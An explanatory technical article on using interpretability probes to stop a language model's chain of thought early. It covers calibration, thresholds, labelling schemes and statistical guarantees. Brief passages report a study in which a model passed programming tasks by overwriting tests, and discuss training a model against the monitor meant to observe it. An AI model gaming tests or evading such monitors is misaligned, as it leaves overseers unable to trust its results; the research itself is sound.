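# Risks of using interpretability probes to control how long a language model reasons

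## What a probe reads and how it comes to control a model

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers and estimates one property from them, such as whether the answer the model has just written is correct. Researchers built probes to study models and later used them to monitor models for signs of misbehaviour. Some systems now also use a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning and give its answer. This saves computation, but it also means the probe's estimates affect the model's output, and it is not clear that they stay reliable when used this way.

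### Tokens, reasoning and activations

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, and then writes its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training template with instructions to put the reasoning between two markers and the answer after them. Only the closing marker separates the two phases, so a program outside the model can end the reasoning by inserting that marker.

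Long reasoning helps models solve hard problems. While DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. But every token takes computation, and models often keep checking an answer that is already right. Early exit can reduce this computation by ending the written reasoning before the model would end it and asking for the answer.

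To predict the next token, a language model runs its computation through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, called an activation or hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations. A probe normally reads only one layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B by testing which layer gave the best predictions. Their probes needed about a million times less computation than the language models used for comparison, mainly because the probed model computes its activations anyway.

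### From an activation to a score

The simplest design is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a toy model's activation is h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0) and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5, 0.9) and b = −0.6. Then w·h = 1.2 − 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, adding b gives 1.8, and the probe's score is σ(1.8), or about 0.86. If the last entry of h were 1.0 instead of 2.0, the same probe would give a score of about 0.71.

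The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut chains of thought into chunks, each containing an intermediate answer, and had another language model mark each answer as right or wrong. They then trained a small neural network to predict the mark from the last-layer activation at the last token of each chunk. After searching over designs, they often chose a network with no hidden layer, which is the linear probe above. This kind of training changes only the probe, not the language model.

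Such a probe has learned a correlation between activations and labels. Even a strong correlation can reflect something other than what the probe was meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, but it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. The probe stopped flagging the question when the word "emergency" was removed.

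A linear probe on a single token also misses whatever the model has computed elsewhere in the text. Attention probes address this by pooling many tokens. They learn two vectors: q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the token contributes. With h_j for the activation at token j,

score = Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), where a_j = e^(q·h_j) / Σ_k e^(q·h_k).

The weights a_j add up to 1. If one token's q·h_j is 3 higher than another's, its weight is about twenty times as large, so a few relevant tokens can receive most of the weight in a long passage.

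How much pooling matters depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from arbitrary points in a reasoning model's chain of thought, which of four options it would finally choose. Single-token linear probes performed near chance, but attention probes succeeded. Zhang and colleagues got good results from single tokens, but their probes read at points where the model had just stated an answer and predicted only whether that answer was right. The difference in reading position probably explains much of the gap.

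Pooling has its own problem with long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed about 10% of the harmful requests in short prompts and 88% of those in very long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate on very long prompts to about 1%. These were user prompts, some close to a million tokens long, so the result does not carry over directly to probes that stop reasoning. But it suggests testing any exit probe on chains of thought as long as those it will be used on.

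### Calibration and thresholds

A score of 0.86 can be treated as a probability only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the answers are right. Among answers that a well-calibrated probe scores at around 0.9, about 90% are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the scores into bins, take the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more scores. An error of zero is perfect. Zhang and colleagues measured errors between 0.01 and 0.14 when they tested each probe on the kind of problem it had trained on.

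Calibration was worse on other kinds of problem. One of their probes, trained on logic puzzles, separated right from wrong answers to AIME problems as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, but its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A probe can thus rank answers correctly while its scores are badly off. This matters for early exit because a fixed cut-off of 0.9 relies on that score meaning the same thing on new questions as on the training set. Boppana and colleagues got better results with probes trained on general-knowledge questions, which stayed well calibrated on harder science questions.

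A score leads to an action only once somebody sets a threshold. At a given threshold, a detector of bad behaviour has a true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of good cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Even at a rate of 1%, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, then out of 100,000 conversations the probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and 999 of the others. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing their threshold.

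The exit threshold, the score at which a system stops the reasoning, involves a different trade-off. Here a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. If the threshold is too low, the system stops the model while its answer is still wrong, whereas a threshold that is too high makes the model use unnecessary tokens, which is the milder error.

### What training does to a model

Unlike the methods described so far, reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. The model writes several responses to a task, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses per question and rewarded mainly correct final answers. Its algorithm, GRPO, takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for the group of responses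 to the same question, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely.

Developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before this stage of training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the objective as

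maximise E[R] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

R is the reward, π_θ the model in training, and π_ref the reference model. The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability π_θ gives a response to the probability π_ref gives it, averaged over responses written by π_θ. The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL term is penalized. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the penalty is partly meant to keep the model near the region where a learned reward was trained, since the reward is less reliable elsewhere.

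The penalty can be very weak. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001, so a response that has become ten times as likely adds only about 0.002 to the penalty in the formula above. The company also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured change from the original model. The penalty also compares probabilities of texts, so it does not directly penalize changes in activations, which are what a probe reads.

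The reason for wanting a brake is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the common version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal will improve the true outcome at first, while the two rise together, but will make it worse past some point. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did use learned rewards for human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

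A probe's score is the same kind of proxy. It tracks correctness, deception or harm only to the extent that the correlation in its training data holds.

### Observing, controlling, training

Whether Goodhart's law applies to a probe depends on what people do with its score. There are three roles to keep apart.

A probe can be used only to observe a model. Boppana and colleagues used one to find out how early in a chain of thought the model's final choice can be read from its activations. They plotted the probe's scores, and the probe did not affect the model's responses. A probe used this way to detect misbehaviour or audit a model is a monitoring probe.

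A probe can control what happens during a response. In the set-up of Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a score above the threshold can trigger a protective measure in place of normal generation, which makes the detector a control probe as well as a monitoring probe. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. Boppana and colleagues likewise used the probes they had built for observation to trigger early exit, without needing to change the classifier.

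Finally, a probe can supply a training signal. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks that it could pass by overwriting the tests instead of solving the problem. They reduced the reward for responses that a probe flagged as this kind of cheating, with the probe's threshold set at a 5% false positive rate. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) express the general idea as L(θ) = R(θ) + λ·ω(θ), where R is the loss on the task (not the reward), ω measures how far the model's internal representations violate a rule, and λ sets the weight of the violation. They acknowledge that training then optimises the model against the instrument meant to observe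 it.

### One request through a system with a control probe

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of exit methods, divides each method into four parts: a rule for when to check, a verifier that judges whether the reasoning so far is enough, a stopping rule, and an intervention that ends the reasoning. Here is how a request might go with a probe as the verifier (the scores are invented).

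A user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. In its chain of thought, the model counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and writes 70. The system detects this intermediate answer and runs the probe on the activation at the last token of the passage. The probe returns 0.31, below the exit threshold of 0.85, so the model continues. It then subtracts 10 because it counted the multiples of 10 twice, and writes 60. When the system checks again, the activation is the one from the toy example, and the probe returns 0.86, which is above the threshold.

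The system now inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and the model answers 60. With a threshold of 0.9, the model could have continued reasoning and might have listed all the numbers to check. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rule on mathematics problems and found that a threshold of 0.85 reduced token use by about 24% with nearly the same accuracy.

The request does not change the model's weights, so the same text still produces the same activations for the next user, and the probe is as accurate as before. But the request does leave a record of the question, the chain of thought that the probe shortened, and the resulting answer. A developer may delete that record or train the next version of the model on it. A developer may also run reinforcement learning with the exit rule switched on, in which case the reward for a response depends on where the probe stopped it, even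 though nobody has written the probe's score into the reward. The central question about these systems is when using a probe to control responses amounts to using it to train the model.

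## How probes decide when a model stops reasoning

To stop a model's reasoning with a probe, a developer collects chains of thought from the model and labels points where the reasoning could have ended. The developer then trains the probe on the activations at those points and sets an exit threshold. When the model answers new questions, the system runs the probe at chosen points and ends the reasoning once the score reaches the threshold. The published designs share this outline but differ in what the probe predicts, so the meaning of a high score also differs.

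### Why developers read activations

The most direct way to find out whether a model could stop reasoning is to interrupt it, close its reasoning and have it answer at once, which is called a forced answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model was told that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and was asked for Allen's age in ten years. Without interruption, it reasoned for 1,060 tokens before giving the correct answer, 109. When forced to answer after 0 or 128 tokens, it gave 99, which is Allen's age today. It gave 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024, so about half of its reasoning came after it could already give the right answer.

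Forced answers require extra computation. Finding the point where the answer settles in a chain of n sentences takes up to n + 1 forced answers, as Scalena, Candussio and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026). A probe adds little computation because it reads an activation the model has already computed. A linear probe on an activation of 5,000 numbers needs about 5,000 multiplications, while a model with 32 billion weights performs roughly 32 billion for every token it writes.

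The size of this advantage depends on the server. Dong and colleagues forced answers at up to 14 points per question, averaging only 4 to 11 tokens each. Through a commercial interface that charged for the whole text again at each check, frequent checking usually cost more than it saved. On servers that could reuse the stored computation for the reasoning so far, the forced answers added between 0.8% and 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. Some stopping rules therefore work without a probe. The rule in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, for example, ends the reasoning when the model is highly confident in a trial answer.

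### Labelling the points where reasoning could end

The designs differ most in how they produce the labels from which a probe learns. Zhang and colleagues had another language model judge the intermediate answers in the text. *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) uses forced answers instead. It can stop the reasoning only at the words "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. To label each of these cues in the training data, the researchers cut the text just before the word, forced an answer and compared it with the correct one. In the example above, a cue after 256 tokens would be labelled "unsafe" and a cue after 512 tokens "safe". The label describes the answer a user would receive if the system stopped there, and producing it requires no second language model.

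In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) looked for the place where the model's final answer, right or wrong, first appears as the result of its reasoning. They labeled every token before that place 0 and every later token 1. Pattern matching produced many false positives, so they had a language model find the passage and then check that it contained the answer. If the check failed, the language model tried again with a list of the passages it had already proposed.

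The difference between a correct answer and a final one matters on questions the model gets wrong. Suppose Qwen3-32B had settled on 119 in the example and never changed it. An accurate correctness probe would give low scores throughout, so the model would reason to the end and still return a wrong answer. A probe that predicts whether an answer is final could stop the model at 119 without making the result worse, but its score would provide no evidence that 119 is right.

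Dong and colleagues measured how much the choice of label affects savings, using a classifier that reads forced answers and text instead of activations. Their label counts a point as safe to stop at if the forced answer is right, or if the model would fail even with full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, their rule saved 19% to 26% of tokens with this label, depending on the model, and 8% to 19.9% with plain correctness labels. The correctness label saved more in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Since the argument concerns labels rather than inputs, it should also apply to probes on activations, although the size of the effect may differ.

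Scalena and colleagues used three labels, which separate a passing guess from a settled one. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded p_i, the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i. (In practice this is the probability of the answer's first token.) They compared it with a cut-off halfway between the probability without any reasoning, p_0, and the probability after all n sentences, p_n:

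τ = p_0 + ½ (p_n − p_0).

If p_0 is 0.3 and p_n is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.6. A sentence gets the label "no guess" if its p_i is at or below the cut-off. If p_i is above the cut-off, the sentence gets the label "final guess" when the forced answer matches the answer after full reasoning, and "mid-guess" when it does not. The answer 119 after 384 tokens would be a mid-guess if the model was confident enough in it, and no guess otherwise.

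Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict which of the four options the model finally chose, so the label is the same at every point in a chain of thought. During training, they cut each chain off at a random point so that the probes would learn to predict the choice at any stage.

### Training the probe and setting the threshold

The labels are usually unbalanced. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 77% of one model's intermediate answers to competition mathematics problems were right, but only 35% of its answers to AIME problems were. A probe could appear accurate by always predicting the more common label. Akgül and colleagues correct for this by weighting each safe example by n / (2n_1) and each unsafe example by n / (2n_0), where n is the number of examples, n_1 the number of safe ones and n_0 the number of unsafe ones. If 200 of 1,000 examples are safe, each safe example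 has a weight of 2.5 and each unsafe one 0.625, so both groups have the same total weight.

This correction also shifts the scores. In the example, a safe cue counts four times as much as an unsafe one, so an otherwise perfect probe would give a score of about 0.8 to a cue with an even chance of being safe. A developer therefore cannot read the score directly as a probability, and has to set the threshold on separate data.

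One way to choose a threshold is to test several on labelled questions and keep the one that best balances accuracy and token use. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off for one small model on competition mathematics. With a threshold of 0.9, the model kept its full accuracy of 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. The threshold of 0.85 mentioned earlier cut token use by 24% but reduced accuracy to 88.2%.

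Akgül and colleagues use split conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from the scores of a separate calibration set. The user chooses a confidence level, and for each new cue the method lists the labels that the calibration data do not rule out at that level. In the worked examples, LYNX stops the model only if "safe" is the only label left. In one example, the model was asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model wrote "Hmm" right after restating the question, and the probe's score was 0.84. Both labels were still possible, so the model continued. It worked out that the answer is 3 and wrote "Wait". The score was now close to 1 and only "safe" remained, so LYNX stopped the model after 258 tokens. Without the stop, the model wrote 1,105 tokens and gave the same answer.

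Akgül and colleagues claim that this method keeps the share of early exits that are wrong at about 1 − c, where c is the confidence level (5% at c = 0.95), if new questions resemble the calibration questions. The formula they print does not support this claim. It sets the threshold from safe cues alone, which determines how many safe cues the system accepts but does not limit how many unsafe ones it accepts. It would also make the system stop more often as c rises, but in their results it stops less often. The rule in their worked examples fits the results better. But ruling out "unsafe" at a given confidence limits errors among cues, and the share of stops that are wrong can still exceed 1 − c. They also calibrated only on competition mathematics and used the same thresholds on other tests, where they acknowledge the guarantee may not hold.

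A more direct approach is to limit the share of questions that early exit loses, meaning those the model answers correctly with full reasoning but wrongly without it. Dong and colleagues do this with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which works for any score. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 100 calibration questions. If a threshold lost 5% of all questions, the chance of at most one loss among the 100 would be about 3.7%, and the chance of at most two would be about 12%. At the usual 5% significance level, a threshold therefore passes with one loss but fails with two. The procedure tests the threshold that allows the most reasoning first, then moves to thresholds that allow less, and ends at the first failure. The developer can then use whichever passing threshold needs the least compute. Dong and colleagues list an earlier method, Thought Calibration, that sets the threshold of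 a probe on activations in this way.

Some designs rely on repeated readings, since a single high score may be a fluke. Nagle and colleagues run their classifier at every token and end the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive, without tuning a threshold for each new task. Scalena and colleagues end it once the probe has predicted "final guess" for several sentences in a row.

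### One chain of thought at two thresholds

The question about Allen's age shows the threshold's effect. The forced answers below came from Qwen3-32B, but the probe scores are invented.

| Reasoning tokens so far | Forced answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 99 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 112 | 0.74 |
| 384 | 119 | 0.55 |
| 512 | 109 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 109 | 0.93 |
| 1,024 | 109 | 0.97 |

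With an exit threshold of 0.7, the system stops the model after 256 tokens, which saves 76% of the reasoning but gives a wrong answer, 112. With the same probe and scores but a threshold of 0.85, the system stops the model after 512 tokens, which saves 52% and gives the correct answer.

Requiring two scores in a row above 0.7 would also have prevented the mistake. The drop to 0.55 would have reset the count, and the model would have stopped after 768 tokens, for a saving of 28%.

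### Obtaining the answer

Once the probe stops the reasoning, most systems insert the marker that closes it, add a short prompt such as "Final answer:" and let the model write the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead used the intermediate answer that the probe had just judged. Boppana and colleagues used the option to which the probe assigned the highest probability, so the model did not write an answer, and the probe controlled what the user received as well as when the reasoning ended. This method works only when the possible answers form a short, fixed list.

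| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it reads | When the reasoning stops | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the answer just stated is right | Last layer, at the end of each passage with an answer | Score passes a fixed threshold | The passage |
| Akgül and colleagues | Whether a forced answer would be right | Three layers, at "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" | Score passes a conformal threshold | The model |
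| Nagle and colleagues | Whether the final answer has appeared | Last layer, at every token | Most of the last ten predictions are positive | The model |
| Boppana and colleagues | Which option the model will choose | One layer, across all tokens so far | One option passes a fixed threshold | The probe |
| Scalena and colleagues | No guess, mid-guess or final guess | One layer, at the ends of recent sentences | Several "final guess" readings in a row | The model |

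### How early the answer becomes readable

Early exit can save much computation only if the model's activations contain the answer well before the model stops by itself. Boppana and colleagues tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected version of a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions mainly require recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

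The researchers compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice from the beginning of its chain of thought. The first was the attention probe. The second was a forced answer, in which they ended the reasoning and compared the probabilities of the four letters. The third was a text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and named the option it was heading towards, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself.

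The probes were trained only on MMLU questions. Averaged over all positions in new chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the model's final choice with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the attention probe was reading information from the model rather than working out the answers itself. Without further training, the best probe was 68% accurate on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% accurate for GPT-OSS.

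On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor could identify the choice only later. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, a weaker contrast between the two tests.

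Reasoning has been described as performative when the text continues as if the question were open, although a probe can already read a confident choice. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned over 90% to one option before the reasoning began, and its prediction did not change. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence in an answer that fits Python 2 rose to 90%. The model's reasoning then identified the difference between the versions and corrected the answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. An exit threshold of 90% would have stopped the model before the correction.

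Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They call this the commitment boundary and define it as the sentence that produces the largest rise in the probability of the forced answer. In the chains of thought of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's open model, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer tends to emerge abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of this model's reasoning tokens, depending on the test, but after only 13% to 23% for Google's Gemma 4.

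To check that the text after the boundary matters less, they changed 20% of the numbers in it and forced a new answer, which stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the first test the model can still read the intact derivation before the boundary. But the result agrees with the finding that forced answers rarely changed after the boundary.

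The two studies disagree about what determines how early an answer settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions, because Scalena and colleagues excluded those that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and those are the questions whose answers would be readable from the start. They also caution that text after the boundary may have uses that a forced answer does not reveal, such as supporting later turns of a conversation.

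### How much the designs save

Boppana and colleagues report that stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. Their abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. All these results depend on the probe choosing among four options, so they do not show what would happen if the model had to write an answer after stopping at the same point.

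Savings on mathematics were smaller for strong models. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, Akgül and colleagues saved 22% of tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at a confidence level of 0.95. Accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 91.0% for full reasoning. At 0.70, the saving rose to 50%, but accuracy fell to 79.8%. For a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, early exit at 0.95 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.2% and used 36% fewer tokens. Early exit can raise accuracy when a model would otherwise abandon a correct answer or reach its length limit before giving one.

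Scalena and colleagues show that waiting longer to stop saves fewer tokens but preserves more accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" reading saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning. Requiring five such readings in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. They report savings of up to 55% in the abstract but up to 35% in the conclusion.

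Fewer tokens also mean faster answers, if the probe takes little compute. Nagle and colleagues use an unusually large classifier, a copy of the model's last layer with a small output stage on top. It slowed token generation by about 11% for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 7.5% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But across four tests of mathematics, programming and science, the reasoning became 14% to 55% shorter on average. On MATH-500, the smaller model's average time per question fell from 33 to 14 seconds.

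Most of these comparisons are with full reasoning, which may make the probe look more useful than it is, because a developer could instead give every question the same token limit. Dong and colleagues compared such a limit with their learned rule, allowing each to lose at most 5% of questions. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed limit saved an average of 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Their rule uses forced answers and text, so these numbers do not apply directly to probes. Zhang and colleagues compared a probe with stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, and the probe gave up to 5 percentage points higher accuracy for the same number of tokens. Scalena and colleagues' probe also did better than cutting each chain of thought at a fixed percentage of its length, but that cut is impossible in practice because the full length is unknown until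 the model finishes.

A rule that adapts to each question is most useful when answers settle at very different times. On GPQA, Dong and colleagues' fixed limit saved less than 5% of tokens because a few questions needed so much reasoning that the limit had to be long for every question. Their learned rule could stop reasoning earlier on the other questions, and it saved between 11% and 19%.

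## What can go wrong while the model's weights stay fixed

A model whose weights stay fixed does not become more likely to produce activations that a probe misjudges, no matter how often the probe stops its reasoning. Failures therefore occur because the probe gives a wrong score or the system turns reasonable scores into bad decisions, not because the model has learned to evade the probe. Developers need to know how common these errors are, because they could otherwise mistake them for effects of training.

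### Many chances to stop too early

A system that checks a chain of thought repeatedly usually stops at the first score above the exit threshold, so a single false alarm can end the reasoning too early. Suppose the model is not ready to answer at any of 20 checks, and the probe has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 100 checks, it is about 87%.

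Errors within one chain of thought are unlikely to be independent, since each check covers a longer version of the same text. The total chance of a false stop would remain 2% if the probe erred at either all 20 checks or none, but would rise to 40% if it never erred more than once in the same chain. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) constructs this worst case for classifiers that can stop at one of L layers. Each exit has an error rate of α, but the first confident exit has an error rate of Lα. The same arithmetic applies when the exits are between passages of reasoning instead of layers.

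The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of checks. To keep the total below 2% over 20 checks, a developer would allow 0.1% at each. This works however the errors are related, but it requires a stricter threshold, so the model often reasons for longer than necessary. A developer can also count errors per question instead of per check. The Learn-then-Test procedure that Dong and colleagues use does this by testing the stopping rule, including all its checks, on each calibration question. The procedure needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

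### How e-processes control repeated checking

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a method that needs no labelled questions. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that works like the wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against a null hypothesis, and cannot expect to profit while that hypothesis is true. After t passages of reasoning, the wealth is

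E_t = (1 + λ_1 φ_1) · (1 + λ_2 φ_2) · … · (1 + λ_t φ_t).

Here φ_t is the evidence from passage t for stopping, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bet λ_t is the fraction of wealth at stake, which lies between 0 and ½ and depends only on earlier passages. The null hypothesis is that φ_t is zero or negative on average, given everything before it. If this is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. This limit covers the whole chain of thought, so the system can check any number of times without further correction.

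With α = 0.1, the system stops the reasoning when the wealth reaches 10. If every passage had φ = 0.4 and every bet were ½, the wealth would grow by 20% per passage and pass 10 after 13 passages. With α = 0.01, the wealth would have to reach 100, which would take 26 passages. One misleading passage has little effect, since it can raise the wealth by at most half.

In the main version of their method, Lee and colleagues make the model answer after each passage and count how many times in a row it has given the same answer, up to eight. They scale and smooth this count, and φ_t is the difference between the result and its slow-moving average. They use a second e-process to collect evidence that agreement is falling, so the system can give up on a question. Without that option and using at most half of the tokens, the method averaged 56.7% accuracy over 12 combinations of model and mathematics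 test. The best rule with a calibrated threshold reached 54.5%, and full reasoning reached 72.6%.

The method's null hypothesis is easy to misread because it describes the signal, not whether the answer is right. Agreement also rises when a model keeps repeating a wrong answer. In that case the null hypothesis is false, and the limit of α does not apply. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and found that at α = 0.1, 26% of all chains of thought stopped at a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one. At α = 0.01, the share was about 13%.

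For signals that drift upwards, they also prove a weaker limit of α·c, where c bounds the expected final wealth. Their measured values of c for stopping with an answer range from 158 to 1,118, so the limit is above 1 even at α = 0.01 and rules nothing out. The e-process solves the problem of repeated checking when the signal doesn't drift, but a developer who wants to limit wrong answers still needs labelled data.

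When Lee and colleagues used the model's confidence as the signal, the evidence grew too slowly, because confidence levelled off near its maximum and no longer differed from its average. A probe score that stays close to 1 would probably cause the same problem, though they did not test the method on a probe that reads activations.

### Using a probe away from its training data

The guarantees of conformal methods require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unsafe stopping points in the calibration data score above a threshold of 0.85, an error rate of 5%. On harder questions, the probe may overrate wrong answers, so that 150 of 1,000 unsafe points score above the same threshold and the error rate rises to 15%. The developer may not notice this without labels for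 the new questions.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a rule for approving the opening part of a chain of thought, with a target error rate of 5%. After calibration on arithmetic problems, the rule had an error rate of 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one test and used them on another. In 18 of 44 pairs, the rules lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating on the new test brought the loss below 5% in every pair. Their rules use forced answers, but a rule based on a probe relies on the same statistical assumption.

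A probe may also have learned a correlation that holds only in its training data. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a linear probe, applied every 250 tokens, with rules based on the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty rules kept false positives under control across the tests, but the probe had difficulty doing so. The paper's explanation is that activations mix several kinds of information and the probe may pick up the wrong one.

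The largest losses appear in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, which retrained two activation-based methods, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, on competition mathematics. On mathematics and science tests, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 74.9% with full reasoning, 55.3% with Thought Calibration and 28.6% with TERMINATOR, slightly below the 29.7% it scored without any reasoning. Most failures came from stopping too early. Distribution shift probably explains only part of the losses, since some tests were close to the training data and the retrained versions may have been weaker than the originals.

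Other probes transferred better. Scalena and colleagues trained theirs on MATH-500 and tested them on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. The probes fired before the answer had settled in 0% to 21% of chains, depending on the model and test, compared with 2% to 16% of new chains from MATH-500. The probe for Gemma 4 fired too early less often on the other tests than on MATH-500. Developers therefore have to measure how well a probe transfers for each model and task.

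A new model version raises the same problem even if the questions stay the same. A linear probe's weights refer to particular entries of the activation, and those entries may not carry the same information after an update. Thresholds on other signals can also fail to transfer between models, but they don't always stop the reasoning too soon. When Lee and colleagues moved a calibrated threshold from one combination of model and test to others, it often stopped the reasoning later than necessary, which wasted tokens.

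### Having an answer and having checked it

Even on familiar questions, a stopping rule can measure the wrong thing. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) distinguish answer readiness, when the model can state a confident or stable answer, from reasoning convergence, when it has stopped making progress. They argue that rules based on readiness can stop a model while it is still exploring or correcting itself.

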